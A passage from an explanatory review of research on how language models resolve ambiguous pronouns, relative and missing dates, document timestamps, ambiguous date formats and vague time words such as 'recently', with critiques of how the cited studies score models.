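When a pronoun had only one plausible referent, all five models were correct at least 90% of the time in every language by the study's rule. Many of these responses were still clumsy. For example, DeepSeek v3 was correct in all 52 English conversations, but in about three in ten it didn't stick to the one plausible referent.

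When two things fitted, an answer counted as correct only if it covered both. A hedge had to mention at least one thing, and a clarifying question always counted. The English results were:

| Model | Ordinary question | With a request for simple language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.06% | 18.06% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.77% | 33.04% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 61.23% | 48.02% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.54% | 11.89% |
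| GPT-4o-mini | 14.10% | 5.29% |

The larger models managed the ordinary question reasonably well, mostly by hedging or by explaining both things. Few responses were clarifying questions, even from GPT-4o, which asked one in 4.76% of cases on average across the five languages. (Models seldom ask about other kinds of ambiguous question either.)

When "Respond in simple language" was added to the prompt, GPT-4o's hedges fell from 35.06% of responses to 1.67%, and about 97% of all the models' responses were plain answers. Ellinger and Groh describe this as a loss of commonsense reasoning, but accuracy barely changed in the conversations where only one referent fitted, so the models could evidently still work out that drums don't fly. They instead left out the second possibility when two referents fitted. People who ask for simple language may be learning English or have difficulty reading, so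 they could find it harder to spot that an answer is about the wrong thing.

When Ellinger and Groh asked GPT-4o to reason first, its accuracy on the ordinary English questions fell from 81.06% to 44.49%. In about half of the conversations, it chose one of the two possible referents and ignored the other. By contrast, Shore and colleagues' step-by-step prompt raised GPT-4o's detection of ambiguity from 22.86% to 93.31%, but the two instructions differed. Ellinger and Groh told the model to try to resolve any ambiguity and to ask only if that failed, while Shore and colleagues told it to check whether several people were equally possible. In both experiments, the model seems to have done more of whatever the instruction put first.

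The order in which things were listed also affected which ones the models talked about. Of the things Llama 3.1 8B talked about when the user wanted simple language, 35% came from the first position in a list of three, 17% from the second and 48% from the last. Each share would be a third if order made no difference. The main results used one fixed order, and average accuracy was lower when Ellinger and Groh tried all the others, so the table above slightly overstates the models' accuracy. Position would also be a poor basis for choosing the name in a system that replaces "it" with a name before searching for documents.

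### Training a model to ask

Ellinger and Groh then used direct preference optimization to try to improve Llama 3.1 8B's responses. In this method, a model learns from pairs of responses to the same input, one preferred and one rejected. The rejected responses were Llama's own mistakes, and the preferred ones came from other models and mentioned everything that fitted and nothing else. All the training conversations were about flying, while the test used the other seven questions.

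After training, the small model's accuracy in test conversations with two possible referents rose from 13.46% to 96.45%. With the request for simple language, it rose from 13.83% to 91.59%. Qwen3-32B, the best model on this test without this training, scored 62.43% and 22.06%. Training the small model on one question changed how it responded to seven others, in five languages.

The scoring rule makes that change look better than it was, because a clarifying question always counts as correct. A model that only asked "Which one do you mean?" would have scored 100%, even on questions where the pronoun had one possible referent. Before training, 91.78% of Llama's responses to the ordinary questions were plain answers. Afterwards, 60.00% were clarifying questions, 36.07% were hedges and 3.74% were plain answers.

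Ellinger and Groh tested the trained model on those clear conversations and report the result in an appendix. Its accuracy was about the same as before, which the rule more or less guarantees. But in all five languages, its responses shifted significantly towards clarifying questions and hedges, and it no longer reliably excluded the referent that made no sense. For example, a user who mentioned a helicopter and a drum, then referred to the one that flies, might have to confirm that they meant the helicopter.

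The training data probably explain this. Only nine of the 1,388 pairs came from conversations in which the pronoun had only one possible referent and a plain answer was best. Ellinger and Groh recommend adding more such pairs, which may well help, but they haven't shown that it does. So far the result resembles the trade-off in AmbiCoref, because the model became much more likely to treat pronouns as ambiguous, including those that weren't.

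They also tested the trained model on words with several meanings and no context. It acknowledged more than one meaning far more often than before training, with the share in French rising from 15.17% to 97.93%. This shows that the new habit extends beyond pronouns. But because every word in the test was ambiguous, the results don't show whether the model would respond differently to unambiguous words.

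### Newer models and the pronoun "they"

The chatbot models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much better at interpreting pronouns. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) compared how people and more than 40 combinations of model and prompt interpreted "they" or a related form such as "them" in 174 Reddit comments. The task was to decide whether the word referred to a group, to no one in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt"), or to one specific person.

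Even a careful reader can find it hard to tell what a pronoun refers to. In one comment, the writer complains about being ignored and finds it discouraging to see "them" post on social media. From that comment alone, "them" could be a band or a company, but an earlier comment in the same discussion mentions "an artist", so it refers to one person.

Kimi K3, an open model that could search the web, got 94.5% right. A majority vote among 48 of the human participants got 86.2%, and the better half of the people who passed an attention check averaged 78.5%. One student scored 95.7%, higher than every model. But the student judged only 48 comments, while the models judged the full set, so a gap of about one percentage point amounts to less than one comment. The highest model score Hartmann reports on the student's 48 comments is 89.9%, which suggests that those comments were harder than average.

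Some of the human errors were disagreements with the rules. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many people ignored this, perhaps because both words take a singular verb. The models followed the instructions. Accepting these people's answer as correct raises the human average by only about one point, which doesn't change the ranking.

Models have improved considerably on this task. GPT-3 did poorly on an early version in 2022, and a Claude model first passed 80% in late 2024. But Hartmann left out comments in which the pronoun was truly ambiguous, so the study measures how well models resolve pronouns, not whether they notice when a pronoun can't be resolved. The Winograd schemas have the same limitation. The task also doesn't require finding the referent, because a model can correctly say that "they" is one person without knowing which person.

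The choice of whether to look up the rest of the discussion came closest to testing detection. Hartmann judged that 34 comments, some of them shown only to the models, couldn't be classified without that context. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, did worse on such comments when it could open the discussion than when it saw the comment alone.

GPT-5 was bad at judging when it needed more context. It opened the discussion for 106 comments, 28 of the 34 that required it and 78 that didn't. When a prompt told it to be more sparing, it opened the discussion for only 25 comments and missed 20 of the 34. The extra text also seems to have confused it. Its accuracy was 84% on the comments whose discussions it opened and 94% on the rest. Part of that gap may be because it opened discussions for harder comments. But it also did worse with access than without on the comments that required context, and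 difficulty can't explain that. Commenters in a long discussion mention many people and use "they" for several of them, so opening it supplies wrong referents along with the missing one.

Context didn't always lower scores. On the comments that people also judged, GPT-5 scored 90.7% without any context, 89.7% with a link to the discussion, and 93.1% when told to request context if it needed any. The two highest model scores in the study came from newer models with access to the discussion. Hartmann recommends having a model first assess whether the pronoun is ambiguous and only then classify it. The study didn't try this, and Shore and colleagues warn that several rounds of prompting might hide the trade-off without removing it from the model.

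### Irrelevant pronouns earlier in the text

Earlier text can influence a model even when it is irrelevant to the pronoun. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five open models choose "he" or "she" to fill the blank in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The pronoun clearly refers to the mechanic, whose gender is unknown.

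The researchers then put another sentence in front, in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her car" will be ready in the morning, making the customer a woman. All five models became more likely to make the mechanic a woman too, although their choice shouldn't have changed, because the mechanic's gender was still unknown. When the customer was a man, most models became somewhat less likely to make the mechanic a woman. Unrelated sentences without pronouns generally had a much smaller effect.

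Without an earlier sentence, four of the five models made choices that partly matched people's stereotypes about which roles are typically female. When an earlier sentence gave the customer a gendered pronoun, that pattern mostly disappeared, and in most models the customer's pronoun predicted the answer better than anything else the researchers measured. A tendency to repeat the last pronoun would explain some of this. Kumar and colleagues used a statistical method to test whether a general shift of that kind could explain all of it, and found that it couldn't for 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model.

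The models were choosing a pronoun rather than interpreting one, and they were small models that had no option to write "they" or to say that the gender was unknown. Kumar and colleagues also didn't test whether people are swayed by a pronoun they have just read. Still, after only one extra sentence, a fact about the customer affected what the models wrote about the mechanic.

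## Missing dates and relative dates

Suppose someone asks in 2026, "Who won the men's football World Cup eight years ago?" A model has to identify the reference time, here 2026, count back to 2018, and then look up the winner, France. If it assumes the year is 2022, it counts correctly to 2014 and names Germany. If it assumes the year is 2024, it arrives at 2016, when there was no World Cup. It can also start from the right year and miscount.

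Without a date, "Who won the men's football World Cup?" could refer to any of more than twenty tournaments. Most people who ask it probably mean the latest one, so the model again needs the reference time to identify that tournament. Other questions contain enough detail that removing the date doesn't change the answer. For example, "Who won the 2006 World Cup final in which Zinedine Zidane headbutted an opponent?" still has a single answer, Italy, without the year.

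Tests of this kind go back to *SituatedQA* (2021), a collection of questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them. The paper estimates that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, the set of Google searches from which AmbigQA also comes, are like this. Crowdworkers supplied other dates and places for such questions, along with the matching answers. A system must give the answer that held at a stated time, for example "as of 2019". Systems trained on older data did about 15 points worse on questions about the present, even when they could search up-to-date documents.

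Piryani and Mozafari (2024), in *Detecting Temporal Ambiguity in Questions*, later labelled 8,162 questions by hand according to whether the answer depends on an unstated time. Researchers can use these labels to test whether a system detects the missing date, separately from whether it can answer the question.

### Replacing or deleting the year

In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) tested how six models from 2023 and 2024 answer questions when the year is deleted or replaced with a phrase such as "17 years ago". They used 3,000 questions that originally ended in a year, from a collection that a program had generated from *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. Many concern minor details, such as what Ankara's official aid bill was for in 1997 (the answer is Cyprus). The models had no documents to consult.

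| Model | Correct with the year | Of those, lost with "N years ago" | Of those, lost with no year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35.2% | 27.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 29.8% | 41.0% | 48.9% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 38.5% | 29.1% | 39.5% |
| Command R+ | 40.4% | 34.3% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4 | 43.3% | 29.7% | 46.9% |

Five of the models kept more of their correct answers with a relative date than with no date. Llama did slightly worse with a relative date than with none.

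Poor arithmetic could be an obvious explanation, so Wallat and colleagues asked the models "What year was 5 years ago?" All six could answer. They concluded that the models could do the necessary reasoning but didn't apply it reliably when they also had to recall a fact. However, the check was fairly easy because five is a small round number, while the original questions required counting back 16 to 36 years from 2023.

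The researchers counted back from the year a model gave when asked "What year do we have?" Their published example turns 2006 into "17 years ago", which puts the present in 2023, although the paper dates from 2025. This choice favours the models, because the questions match the year they give as the present. A real user in 2025 would have written "19 years ago", and a model counting from 2023 would have arrived at 2004 instead of 2006.

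### Answers lost and answers gained

The losses in the table look worse than the fall in accuracy would. Let *a* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly with the year, and *k* the share that it answers correctly both with the year and after the edit. The reported loss is

1 − *k*/*a*,

which for Llama is 1 − 13.2/26.3, or about 50%. But a model can also get a question right only after the edit. If *g* is the share of such questions, accuracy after the edit is *k* + *g*, and the relative fall in accuracy is

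1 − (*k* + *g*)/*a*.

The reported loss leaves out *g*, so it can never be negative. Any edit that makes a model switch some answers at random will produce a loss, even if the model gains as many correct answers as it loses.

A later experiment measured how often answers switch when the date changes but shouldn't matter. The software that formats messages for many open models inserts today's date into the system prompt, the hidden instructions before the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only that date on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions. When they changed it from one date to another between 2024 and 2026, a median of 6.6% of the items switched between correct and incorrect. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Overall accuracy changed by about two points because the gains and losses largely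 cancelled out.

Llama 3.1 8B, which is in both studies, switched on 6.3% of the items on average. If half of those switches were from right to wrong, and the news questions behaved similarly, random variation would lower Llama's 26.3% accuracy by about 3 points. That is 12% of its correct answers, compared with a reported loss of 50%. The estimate is rough because the tests are so different, but it suggests that random variation explains some, but far from all, of Llama's loss.

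Wallat and colleagues could have measured this variation directly. They also moved the year from the end of each question to the beginning, which doesn't change its meaning. For that edit, they reported only overall accuracy, which rose by 1% to 5% in relative terms. The number of correct answers lost would have been a good baseline.

They did report ordinary accuracy for three of the models, GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Command R+, on 1,000 other questions in an experiment on rewording. Going by those figures, the models lost between 19% and 23% of their accuracy when a question used a relative date, and between 23% and 42% when the year was missing. The table shows larger losses for the same models, 28% to 34% for relative dates and 40% to 47% for missing years, because it counts only lost answers.

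A language model judged the answers in the table, and its verdicts matched a person's on 99 of 100 answers. Command R+'s loss from relative dates was 34.3% with this judge, but 61.5% when responses had to contain the exact reference answer. All the results come from single runs.

### What a missing year does to the score

Wallat and colleagues point out that deleting the year from a question can lower a model's score in two ways. The question may now have several valid answers, of which the test accepts only the original one, or it may still have one answer but give the model less information for finding it. The score doesn't separate these cases, so when GPT-4 lost 47% of its score, some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct for another year.

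In their published example, they asked a model which team the footballer Bernardo Corradi played for in 2006, and it answered "Fiorentina". When they replaced the year with "17 years ago", it answered "Inter Milan", and when they gave no date, it answered "Italian National Team". Asked when Corradi had played for Fiorentina, it correctly answered that he never had. He began 2006 at Parma and moved to Manchester City that summer, so even the question with an explicit year has two correct answers.

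A wrong year seems to be worse than a missing one. Wallat and colleagues also shifted the year in each question by one, five or ten years while keeping the original reference answer. A one-year shift reduced GPT-4's score from 43.1% to 13.3%, whereas at least 23.0% of its answers were correct with no year. Some of this drop reflects correct behaviour, because a model that correctly answers for the altered year gets no marks. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because five of the six models have identical scores for shifts of one and ten years, which looks like a copying error. Even so, the models clearly use the year in the question, so a model whose reference time is off by a year will look for the wrong year's fact.

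### Finding the present year

People use a model for months or years after its training ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) measures which year models treat as the present. One test asks the model for the year. The other gives it the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compares the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The model's implied present is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past ones.

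In 13 models without instruction training, the implied present was on average about ten months from the end of the training data. The year these models stated when asked was unstable, and in the OLMo 2 models it settled on 2023, the last year of the training data, only after instruction training. A model with no date in its input will therefore tend to count relative dates from roughly the end of its training data.

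The usual remedy is to put the date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with every year from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model that had seen such prompts in training stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but the present implied by its verb tenses matched the prompt in only 1.7% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model, stated the right year every time and shifted its verb tenses correctly for 53.3% of the years. Real users would never supply most of these years, so a model might adapt better to a change of a year or two. They also didn't test relative dates, so it's unclear whether a model counting back "five years" starts from the year it would state or the one its verb tenses imply.

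Supplying the date also complicates testing. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation tools and found that none uses a fixed date by default. The correct answer to a question about "eight years ago" changes with the year of the test, so researchers who don't record the date can't repeat the experiment.

### Counting when the starting date is known

When a question states the starting date, the model doesn't have to work out today's date. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tests models this way on Bangladeshi customs rules, which the government has amended many times since 1969. In 463 of the questions, the model gets a date and an interval, such as "three years later", and has to work out which rule was in force at the resulting date. Another 363 questions state the date outright. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among nine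 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| What the model could consult | Date stated | Date to be worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29–46% | 4–12% |
| Up to ten retrieved clauses | 47–67% | 19–48% |
| The documents behind the question | 52–75% | 36–68% |

The questions in the two columns are different, so the gap isn't purely due to counting. Still, it is large and appears for every model in every row, except that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better on the relative dates (68.0%) than on the stated ones (64.1%) when it had the right documents.

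The scoring partly shows where the models went wrong. An answer with a correct date but the wrong rule could earn at most half a mark, and Sobhani and colleagues report these part marks separately. Without documents, GPT-5.2 gained 20.7 points from them, so it must have given at least one correct date with the wrong rule on at least 41% of the questions. In those cases the model got the date right but failed to recall or find the law in force then. Relative dates also make searching harder, because the question doesn't contain the date that would identify the right document.

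Converting relative dates to actual dates when writing the text avoids having to calculate them later. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember long-term work with users, requires this. If a user says "yesterday", the agent's stored note must contain the actual date whenever the date of the conversation makes it possible to work out, because a note that still contains "yesterday" becomes misleading a day later. The agent may keep a vague word such as "recently", a kind of word TRAVELER also tests, but must not invent a date for it.

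### Dates attached to documents

A model that searches the web before answering may receive several dates with each page, such as the date of the text and the date a program fetched a copy. Only the first helps determine which of two versions is more recent, since fetching an old page today doesn't update it.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa et al., 2026) tested whether models keep these dates apart. One question asks which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris plays for, as of 16 July 2025. The model receives two versions of his Wikipedia page: one from August 2024, which lists the Columbus Blue Jackets, and one from 8 July 2025, which lists the Boston Bruins. Each version also has a fetch date. In one condition, the newer version's fetch date is 16 July and the older version's is 17 July. In the other, the researchers swapped the fetch dates and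 changed nothing else. The correct answer in both conditions is the Bruins.

Across 595 pages, accuracy fell by 37.6 to 51.4 points in all five open models when the older version was given the fetching date that matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Phi-4 from 51.0% to 3.7%. In place of the correct answers they lost, the models mostly gave the outdated ones. They seem to have used the fetching date to decide which version the question was about, even though the input also included each version's true date.

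Telling the models not to choose by fetching date hardly helped. In a further test on 128 other pages, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points despite that instruction. The effect did not depend on the models remembering an athlete's former team, since accuracy fell even more, by 92 to 96 points, with invented companies and people. Those records were very short, so the models had little other information to use. Swapping two dates that were both far from the date in the question made much less difference.

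When Qwen3.5-35B reasoned before answering, its loss fell from 30.1 to 11.1 points. Two stronger commercial models from 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed only small effects on the Wikipedia pages and rarely switched to the outdated answer on the invented records. Oh and colleagues chose the fetching dates themselves and don't know how often models receive such dates in practice, though some web-search services supply them. For a system built on a small open model, leaving the fetching date out seems safer than including it with an explanation.

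### Dates that can be read two ways

A complete date can also be ambiguous. "03/07/2023" is 3 July to a British reader and 7 March to an American one. This ambiguity affects the 132 dates each year on which the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month.

In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) included this format in a test of date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. They translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and wrote the dates in every version four ways, for a total of 15,000 questions. GPT-4o, one of the 20 models they tested, averaged 62.7%, ranging from 51.7% in Hausa to 71.3% in Arabic.

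The researchers mainly asked why some date formats are harder for models than others. Models process text in chunks called tokens, which can split a year into single digits or break up the name of a month. In languages with little training data, such as Hausa, this splitting predicted errors better than how regularly the model's internal representations placed years in order along a line. The reverse was true in languages with plenty of training data.

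A judge model compared each answer with a list of accepted forms, such as "03/04/2025" and "3 April 2025", and marked it correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer could be marked incorrect because the model read "03/07/2023" as 7 March instead of 3 July or because it miscounted the days, so the scores don't show how often models misread the date. Wallat and colleagues met the same ambiguity when they marked dates in models' answers, and assumed the day-first format that their prompt had asked for.

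### Counting from another event

In a story, the reference time is often another event. To place "the week before the interview", the reader has to know when the interview was, and the narrator may not say until later. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 short English narratives of this kind for *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Only 22 of them mention a year or a day of the month. Five models received each story with a list of its events, typically about 17, and had to choose from 13 relations, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps", to describe how each pair of events related in time.

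The main score was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the 13 relations so that a rare relation counts as much as a common one. The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 0.270 out of 1, and GPT-6-Luna came second with 0.215. Always answering "before" would score 0.058 but label 60.7% of the pairs correctly, more than any model did.

Much of this was a formatting problem. The models had to write their answers as a grid, and a row with one symbol too many or too few counted as blank. DeepSeek lost 40% of its answers, mainly in this way. It was right about 75.3% of the pairs it answered, compared with 59.4% for always answering "before" on the same pairs. When the researchers recovered what they could from the faulty rows, DeepSeek's macro-F1 rose only to 0.301, so the models also had trouble working out how events relate in time. They did worst on flashbacks, where the story mentions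 the later event first, and they almost never recognised when two events partly overlapped.

The reference answers are also imperfect. Each story had a single annotation, and the annotated relations contradict one another in 32 of the 360 stories. Excluding those stories raised DeepSeek's score slightly, to 0.290.

### "Previous dose"

The word "previous" also needs a moment to count from, and two readers of the same document can choose different ones. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, studied this in pipelines, where one model drafts a text, a second checks it and a third settles any disagreement. ("Deictic" words are those whose referent depends on the speaker's standpoint, such as "now" or "here".)

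In the central example, a patient's dose went from 15 mg to 20 mg six weeks ago, and the draft proposes 25 mg. The draft must also include the previous dose, which the patient should return to if there are side effects. The right answer is 20 mg, the dose before the proposed change, but the patient's record has a field labelled "Previous Dose: 15mg", which refers to the dose before the change six weeks ago. A checker that relies on this label will wrongly report 20 mg as an error, and if the third model agrees, the plan will list the wrong dose to return to.

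Ekekezie wrote ten scenarios like this, each in three versions. In one version, the draft is right and the checker's objection is wrong. In the other two, the draft is wrong and the objection is right, but only one of these objections includes the explanation that going back means returning to the value before the proposed change. The drafts and objections were fixed texts, so the experiment tested only the third model, which had to decide whether the objection was correct.

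The objection is correct in 20 of the 30 items, so a model that always agreed with the checker would be right 67% of the time without understanding anything. Ekekezie therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct objections that the model accepts and the share of mistaken objections that it rejects. A model that always agrees, or always disagrees, gets 0.5.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 0.156, far below what it would have got by ignoring the question. That fits a model that usually relies on the label. If it takes "previous" to mean 15 mg, it will wrongly agree with the checker when the draft has 20 mg and wrongly agree with the draft when it has 15 mg. With the most reasoning, GPT-5.2 reached 0.942. Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 0.94 at every setting, and its low setting beat GPT-5.2's best result at about 5% of the cost.

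Each model judged every item at least 20 times, so these scores are fairly precise for these items. They are much less informative about new items, because there were only ten scenarios, all involving the same kind of confusion. Even a model that got all ten right could plausibly fail on about 30% of similar cases. The large rise in GPT-5.2's score is hard to explain by chance, but the small difference between its best score and Gemini's could easily disappear with other scenarios.

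Ekekezie recommends stating the referent explicitly at each stage of a pipeline. Here the instruction could ask for "the dose in effect before this change", and the field could be "dose before the last increase". The experiment didn't test this wording, so we don't know how much it would help a model like GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

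## Vague time words such as "recently"

Knowing the reference time is enough to turn "yesterday" into a date, but not "recently", because "recently" is vague. The word "just" has the same problem. If "I just had lunch" is true ten minutes after the meal, one more minute can hardly make it false. Yet if we keep adding minutes, the meal is eventually a week old and the sentence is clearly false. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox.

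How much time a word like "just" covers also depends on the event. Van Jaarsveld and Schreuder (1985), in *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials*, compared "John has just smoked a cigarette" with "John has just married". John probably smoked the cigarette minutes ago, but the wedding could have been weeks ago. They argued that the time span depends mostly on how long the event usually lasts and how often it happens.

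### Measuring what people mean

Words like "recently" have no single correct date, but a survey can measure how well each one fits at different distances in time. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings from native English speakers. A participant might read that Tom's birthday was one day ago, then rate the statement "Tom had his birthday recently". The survey covered six events, from brushing teeth to getting married, and four expressions ("just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago"), each tested at seven lengths of time. A hundred people rated each event, giving 16,800 ratings, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

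They then fitted a curve to the ratings:

fit = exp(−½ [(Φ(*t*/σ) − μ) / *s*]²)

Here *t* is the time since the event, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0.5 for an event happening now towards 1 for one long past. The parameter σ depends only on the event and sets the time scale, while μ and *s* depend only on the word and determine which region of that scale it covers.

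With the published values, the fit of "just" drops to 0.5 about an hour after someone brushes their teeth, two weeks after a birthday and three and a half months after a wedding. The fit of "recently" drops to 0.5 after about two hours, a month and seven and a half months, respectively. These figures are rough because the published values are rounded.

Kenneweg and colleagues describe Φ(*t*/σ) as the probability that the event can be said to have happened before now. Taken literally, this gives yesterday's birthday only about a 50% chance of being in the past, so the formula makes more sense as a way of rescaling time. *PAA* (2026), a mathematical framework for uncertain times, leaves open whether words such as "recently" stand for lengths of time or for degrees of confidence that one thing came before another.

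On average, the curve was 0.20 away from an individual rating. Fitting a separate curve to each event-word pair did no better. Some of this error must come from people disagreeing, which no curve can remove. The error was largest for "some time ago", at 0.28, so people probably agree least about that phrase.

### Questions about household events

The same research group used surveys of this kind to score language models in *TRAVELER*. Each question comes with the current date and time and a list of invented household events, such as Tom eating risotto in the kitchen, with the date and time of each. The model doesn't need to recall anything or guess the year, unlike in the tests of relative dates in factual questions.

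Of the 3,300 questions, 1,100 are explicit, 1,100 are relative and 1,100 are vague. Explicit questions contain a date, month or year, such as "on 2023-09-29". Relative questions contain expressions such as "yesterday" or "last month", and vague questions contain one of the four expressions from the earlier survey. The lists come in eleven lengths, from 5 to 100 events. Most questions ask who did something, whether a particular person did it, or how often.

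The researchers tested four models from 2024. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over all list lengths.

| Kind of question | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Relative | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Vague | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

(One sentence in the paper credits the 0.45 to the larger Llama model, but the paper's own table and discussion give it to the smaller one.)

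Every model did worse on relative dates than on explicit ones. GPT-4 averaged 94% on the two question types together when the list had five events, and 71% when it had fifty. As lists grew from 5 to 100 events, accuracy fell by 29 to 39 points on relative questions, depending on the model, and by 10 to 18 points on explicit ones. The main difficulty was probably finding the matching events in longer lists, rather than interpreting words like "yesterday".

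The relative questions also include some like "When was the last time Tom washed a mug in the kitchen?", a type that the other two groups lack. These can't explain the gap either, since their average of 0.57 is almost the same as the average for all relative questions.

Accuracy on vague questions fell by 19 to 34 points as the lists grew. The prompt may have made these questions harder than necessary. The researchers tried twelve prompts on explicit and relative questions and kept the one that worked best across the models. That prompt tells the model to go through the events and pick out those whose date matches the question, but a question with "recently" has no date to match.

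### Scoring an answer that has no correct date

A program can work out the correct answers to explicit and relative questions from the list. For vague questions, the researchers ran seven new surveys, one per household activity, each with 50 native speakers. Participants rated "just" and "recently" for events up to two days old, and the other two phrases for events up to a week old. The researchers used the median rating as the probability *p* that the word fits an event of that type and age.

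Several events in the list may match a question. If their probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the probability that the word fits at least one of them is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

The answer "yes" scores *P*, and "no" scores 1 − *P*.

The paper works through the question "Did Tom eat risotto in the kitchen a long time ago?" The list contains two such meals, one two hours ago and one a week ago. According to the survey, "a long time ago" has a probability of 0 for the first and 0.75 for the second. So *P* = 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0.75) = 0.75, and a model scores 0.75 for answering "yes" and 0.25 for answering "no".

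No answer to this question can score 1. The best possible score on a yes/no question is the larger of *P* and 1 − *P*, which is at least 0.5 and equals 1 only when *P* is 0 or 1. A model that knew the survey results and always chose the better answer would still average less than 1 if any of the questions were borderline, though it could score 1 on every explicit question.

*TRAVELER* scores counting questions similarly, but their highest possible score can be even lower. If three events match, each with a probability of 0.5, the most likely counts are one and two. Each of these counts has a probability of 3/8, so the best possible score is 0.375.

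The averages of 0.84 and 0.39 are therefore on different scales, and the 45-point gap between them doesn't measure how much worse the models understand vague words. Comparing the scores would require at least the best possible score on the same vague questions, which the researchers don't report.

The ceiling matters more when more events are borderline. The events span almost nine months, so if they are spread evenly, fewer than 3% fall in the final week, the longest period in the surveys. A risotto eaten in March is clearly too old for "just" or "recently", so "no" scores 1. The ceiling for these words should usually be close to 1, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. "Some time ago" is more difficult because the curve that Kenneweg and colleagues fitted to their earlier survey levels off at about 0.5 for very old events, where either answer would score about 0.5.

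### Are the ratings probabilities?

The scoring method also treats a rating as a probability, which is questionable. A median of 0.75 could mean that most participants found "a long time ago" fairly suitable for a week-old risotto. If so, nearly all of them might have answered "yes", yet a model that gave the same answer would lose a quarter of the mark.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that whether the phrase fits one event is independent of whether it fits another. Suppose Tom ate two risottos on the same evening, and "a long time ago" has a probability of 0.7 for each. The formula gives 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. But if the doubt is about where "a long time ago" begins, the phrase fits both meals or neither, and the probability should stay at 0.7. This makes no difference in the paper's example, because one of the two probabilities is 0. It could matter more in long lists, where more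 events match.

One way around these problems is to have the model rate the same statements that people rated, and then compare the ratings. A model can then score perfectly even on borderline cases. *VAQUUM* (2025) does this for vague quantity words, such as "few" and "many", using pictures of objects. The models followed human judgements to some extent, but how closely depended on the test method.

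### Models from 2025 and 2026

No published study seems to have tested vague time words on models from 2025 or 2026. The journal version of *TRAVELER*, published in 2026, still covers only four models. Newer models would probably do much better on the long lists, but that wouldn't show whether they use the same cutoff for "recently" as people do.

The closest newer work is *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), which measures how Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, turns ten intensity words into numbers. The model tended to give different words similar numbers. The paper acknowledges that people might do the same, and there is no human survey to compare with yet, so it's impossible to tell whether the model misunderstands the words.

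### What a good response would contain

When the answer is a single event with a known date, the model can give the date. If someone asks whether Tom has eaten risotto recently, "Yes, at 20:27 this evening" is more useful than "yes". The date helps even more in a borderline case, because an answer like "The last time was a week ago, on 22 September" lets the user, rather than the model, decide whether a week is recent.

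When a question with "recently" asks for a count or a long list, the model has to choose a cut-off. A good response to "How often has Tom cooked recently?" states that cut-off, as in "Four times in the past week." The user can then ask for the past month instead.

A single cut-off would not suit every question, since a month is a long time for meals but a short time for marriages. *Question Answering over Linked Data with Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Schmidt, Kenneweg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses the period according to the event. It uses the fitted curves described above, extended to everyday activities, and keeps the times at which the word's fit is at least 0.6. For eating, "just" means 0 to 140 minutes ago, and "a long time ago" means more than 62,545 minutes (about 43 days) ago. The system then searches a database of household events for that period.

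Its answers exactly matched the reference answers for 85% to 91% of test questions, depending on how it chose among possible database searches. But the researchers used the same curves to produce the reference answers, so the result shows that the system can turn a question into a search, not that its periods match what people mean. At least one period doesn't match well. The 43-day cut-off for "a long time ago" excludes a meal eaten a week ago, although participants in the *TRAVELER* survey gave the phrase a median rating of 0.75 for a risotto eaten that long ago. A user who saw the cut-off could correct it.

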